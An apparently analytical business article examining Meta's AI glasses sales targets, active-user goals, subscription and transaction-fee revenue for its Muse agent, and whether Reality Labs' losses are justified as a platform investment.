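According to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), the research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped 4.2 million AI glasses worldwide in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier. That implies companies shipped about 1.85 million in the first half of 2025. Even if Meta accounted for all of them, it would have sold more than 5 million of its 7 million pairs in the second half of that year. To reach 10 million, Meta had to roughly double those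 second-half sales. The comparison is approximate because Omdia counts shipments and EssilorLuxottica counts sales.

Such a target was ambitious but not absurd in May. Meta shipped 3.4 million pairs in the first half of 2026, which by the same reasoning was at least 80% more than a year earlier, and Himel had several new models coming.

Growth then slowed in the third quarter. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that wearables revenue rose 20% at constant exchange rates. According to EconoTimes, revenue was €486 million, up from €402 million a year earlier, and these figures include Nuance Audio, EssilorLuxottica's hearing devices. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story, reports that sales of the Ray-Ban smart glasses had grown faster earlier in the year. EssilorLuxottica was cautious about the fourth quarter,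 and analysts at Bernstein thought this sensible because Google's glasses were about to arrive.

If the number of pairs also grew by 20% over the half-year, Meta would sell between 6 and 7 million. The true number could be higher, because revenue grows more slowly than unit sales when customers choose cheaper models, and because the new Ray-Bans came out only at the end of the third quarter. It is also unclear how much revenue from the Meta-branded glasses goes to EssilorLuxottica.

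Meta's revenue supports this. In the first half of 2026, Reality Labs took in $833 million and Meta shipped 3.4 million pairs of glasses, so revenue was at most $245 a pair, and less once Quest headset sales are subtracted. If Meta had sold 5 million devices in the third quarter, half of Himel's target, it would have taken in at most $89 for each. Meta had not cut its prices by nearly that much, so it almost certainly sold far fewer than 5 million by the end of September. That left most of the target for the last three months of the year, which Meta won't report on until early 2027.

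Himel also counted on selling in more countries, which may become harder. Norway's government said in October that it would propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in places such as parks, beaches, schools and museums. People could still buy the glasses but would have fewer places to wear them.

### Why the user target was so low

The memo's other target was 6.8 million monthly active users of wearables by the end of 2026, fewer than the number of glasses sold in 2025. Adding the 3.4 million pairs shipped in early 2026 and the 10 million devices Himel hoped to sell to the 2025 sales would bring the two-year total to more than 20 million, so he was apparently planning for one active user for every three devices.

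Some people stop wearing their glasses. Techsponential's analyst, for example, keeps a pair of display glasses in a drawer most of the time, and that pair still counts as a sale. But if two out of three devices went unused, Meta would have a much more urgent problem than sales, and an executive who expected that would have little reason to focus on selling more.

Repeat buyers alone can't explain the gap either, since the average user would need to have bought three devices. Some people replace an old pair or own both sunglasses and clear lenses. Meta may also count a pair as sold when a shop orders it, before anyone uses it. Each probably explains a small part of the gap.

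A narrow definition of "active" fits best, because Himel wanted to earn money from software and it would make sense for him to track people who use the AI assistant in a given month. Someone who wears the glasses mainly for podcasts and calls might not count. None of the accounts of the memo gives Meta's definition. The Decoder reports Zuckerberg's statement that daily use of the glasses had tripled in a year, but the statement didn't include a number of users.

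The explanation matters for the rest of Himel's plan because someone who uses the glasses for podcasts might eventually pay for a better assistant, but someone who has stopped wearing them almost certainly won't.

The Muse agent passed 6.8 million users within weeks, mostly on phones and computers people already owned. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up in a month and a half. About 25% used it on any given day.

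### Charging for software

A hardware margin is the part of a device's price that remains after the cost of making and selling it. If Meta kept $50 from a $299 pair of glasses, an invented but plausible figure, it would earn that money once but pay for the servers that answer the wearer's questions for as long as the wearer kept asking. At that margin, Reality Labs would have had to sell another 380 million pairs in 2025 to cover its loss that year from hardware alone. A subscription at $7.99 a month brings in about $96 a year per customer, which is why Himel wanted income beyond hardware margins.

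Meta introduced its first subscriptions for Meta AI the same week the memo leaked. The Decoder describes two tiers, Meta One Plus at $7.99 a month and Meta One Premium at $19.99. Subscribers get more computing power, longer reasoning and more generated images and videos. Meta launched the tiers in its main apps and said they would come to the glasses soon. Engadget reports that Meta was also using the Meta One payment system for exclusive features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

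These benefits suit a phone better than glasses. Most of Meta's glasses can't show images or video, and a wearer who asks a quick question wants a fast answer more than long reasoning. Meta would need to offer something useful on glasses to persuade wearers to subscribe.

Hearing Assistance, a paid feature for Meta's glasses announced at Connect, is the clearest example so far of Himel's idea of charging for software that sets the devices apart. Techsponential praises the glasses' microphones, and a wearer who has trouble following a conversation could benefit from them without taking out a phone. The feature could also compete with EssilorLuxottica's Nuance Audio, so EssilorLuxottica may have mixed feelings about it.

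Himel expected the Hatch agent to bring in subscriptions too. Muse's paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month, well below the $200 that The Information had reported as the possible maximum. Zuckerberg said on the October call that the paid plans are for people who want the most advanced models or extra tokens. Companies can also pay to use Muse at work or to help their business grow.

For everyone else, Meta will rely on the transaction fees that Zuckerberg described at Connect, which it expects businesses to pay. On the October call, he said more than a quarter of the agent's users shop with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average. Offering a free agent that earns fees differs from the business model in accounts of the memo, where subscriptions were the main source of software income. It also requires far more users, because a small fee on an occasional purchase is worth much less than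 $20 a month.

The last part of the plan is a developer platform where outside companies can upload apps for the wearables, according to The Decoder. Meta could take a share of what customers pay for apps, as Apple and Google do on phones, but developers won't do much work for a new device until it has a large audience. Good apps would probably benefit Meta sooner by helping it sell more glasses.

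### What software would have to earn

If all 6.8 million active users paid $19.99 a month, Meta would collect about $1.63 billion a year:

6.8 million × $19.99 × 12 ≈ $1.63 billion

That is 8.5% of the 2025 loss, before subtracting computing costs. The next table repeats the calculation for other prices and shows how many people would have to pay each price to cover the whole loss.

| Monthly price | Income if all 6.8 million pay | Share of the 2025 loss | Payers needed to cover the loss |
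|---|---|---|---|
| $7.99 (Meta One Plus) | $0.65 billion | 3% | 200 million |
| $19.99 (Meta One Premium) | $1.63 billion | 8.5% | 80 million |
| $100 (top Muse plan) | $8.2 billion | 43% | 16 million |
| $200 (highest reported price for Hatch) | $16.3 billion | 85% | 8 million |

Reality Labs would still have made a loss even if every active user had paid $200 a month. Only a minority of people pay for a service that has a free version. If one in ten users subscribed to Meta One Premium, the income would be $163 million, enough to cover about three days of the division's losses.

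Computing costs reduce these amounts further. Zuckerberg said Muse was very expensive to run in the near term but Meta expected to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. If serving a $20 subscriber costs $15 a month today (another invented figure), a tenfold improvement would raise what Meta keeps from $5 to $18.50. But subscribers may use a faster and better agent more often, and an agent on glasses would also have to process sound and pictures. Computing costs were also one reason Meta had not yet released Muse worldwide, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026), a Chinese report on the call.

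Much of this income might never appear in Reality Labs' results. Meta reports its results in two segments, Reality Labs and the Family of Apps, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp "and other services". If someone subscribes to Muse on a phone and then uses it on glasses, Meta would probably count the revenue under the Family of Apps. The glasses could therefore help Meta earn money while Reality Labs continued to report large losses.

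To close the gap, several things would have to change at once. Here is a generous scenario for a future year, starting from the $15 billion loss that Meta expects in 2027:

- Wearables have 50 million active users, seven times Himel's target. A fifth of them pay $19.99 a month, and Meta keeps half after computing costs. This brings in $1.2 billion.
- Meta sells 20 million more devices a year than it does now and keeps $50 from each, for $1 billion.
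- Each of the 50 million users buys $1,000 of goods a year through Muse, and Meta takes a 2% fee, for another $1 billion.

These add up to $3.2 billion, about a fifth of what Meta would need. The rest would have to come from many more users, much higher fees or lower spending.

Lower spending is the most dependable of these because Meta controls it. The layoffs in January 2026 removed about 10% of Reality Labs' staff, and Meta also closed three virtual reality studios, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*. Zuckerberg has since said that Meta will release new virtual reality devices only when it has "major breakthroughs". But Output Lag links the smaller loss expected in 2027 to a shift in spending towards AI, and moving money to another part of the company improves Reality Labs' results without improving Meta's overall finances.

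Fees offer the best chance of a very large income, but only at the scale Zuckerberg hopes for. At 2%, Meta would need $750 billion of purchases a year to earn $15 billion. Muse's first 10 million users would each have to spend an unrealistic $75,000 a year to reach that total, but a billion users would need to spend only $750 each. Most of those billion people would be using phones, so fees are a much better argument for the agent than for the glasses.

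### Whether the losses are an investment

Meta defends the spending by saying it is building its own platform, free of the rules that Apple and Google set for phone apps. In 2022 Meta estimated that one change to Apple's privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year. Meta still lists its dependence on mobile operating systems it doesn't control as a business risk.

On this view, revenue of $2.2 billion is the wrong measure of what the spending is worth. Meta's apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion in 2025, and Reality Labs' loss was equal to about 19% of that. That is expensive insurance, but losing access to customers on phones could cost far more. Social Media Today says Meta hopes glasses will eventually replace the smartphone. If they did, the company that made the most popular glasses could also set the rules for everyone else.

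Meta shipped 81% of all AI glasses in the first half of 2026, according to Omdia, in a market that had more than doubled in a year. The glasses could increase Meta's advertising earnings. Zuckerberg said users will be able to let Muse improve the content and ads they see across Meta's apps, and the more someone uses the agent, the more information it has to do this.

One reason for doubt is that Reality Labs has brought in little revenue so far. Glasses sales soared in 2025, but the division's revenue rose by less than 3%, so the growth in glasses did little more than replace falling headset sales. S&P Global (2025) saw "little visibility" into when the losses would improve. Analysts at that time expected Reality Labs to bring in $2.83 billion in 2026. It brought in $1.28 billion in the first nine months, so it would need $1.55 billion in the last quarter to meet that forecast, 63% more than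 in the same quarter of 2025.

The platform also still depends on other companies. Meta's glasses rely on a phone for their app and usually for their connection, so Apple and Google can affect how well they work, and both companies are preparing glasses of their own. Meta also relies on EssilorLuxottica for lenses, opticians and its best-known brand. Selling millions of accessories for other companies' phones could be a good business, but it wouldn't give Meta the control that is supposed to justify the losses.

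After Meta's second-quarter results, when its shares fell by 10%, Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester said the company was again spending heavily before proving there was demand, as it had with the metaverse (quoted in 钟, 2026, *扎克伯格All in AI*). He added that people are adopting AI and getting value from it, which was much less true of the metaverse. His point about demand applies more strongly to wearables than to AI in general, since people can use Muse without them.

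Meta can afford the losses, but less comfortably than before. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $8.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $784 million a year later. In the third quarter it was negative by $2.12 billion, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the pressure to legal settlements and AI spending. Reality Labs is a smaller part of the problem, but its third-quarter loss was almost twice the shortfall. When the apps produced far more cash than Meta could use, investors could treat the division as a long-term bet on a successor to the phone. It now competes for money with data centres that also run Muse, which already has the users Himel hoped to find for the glasses.
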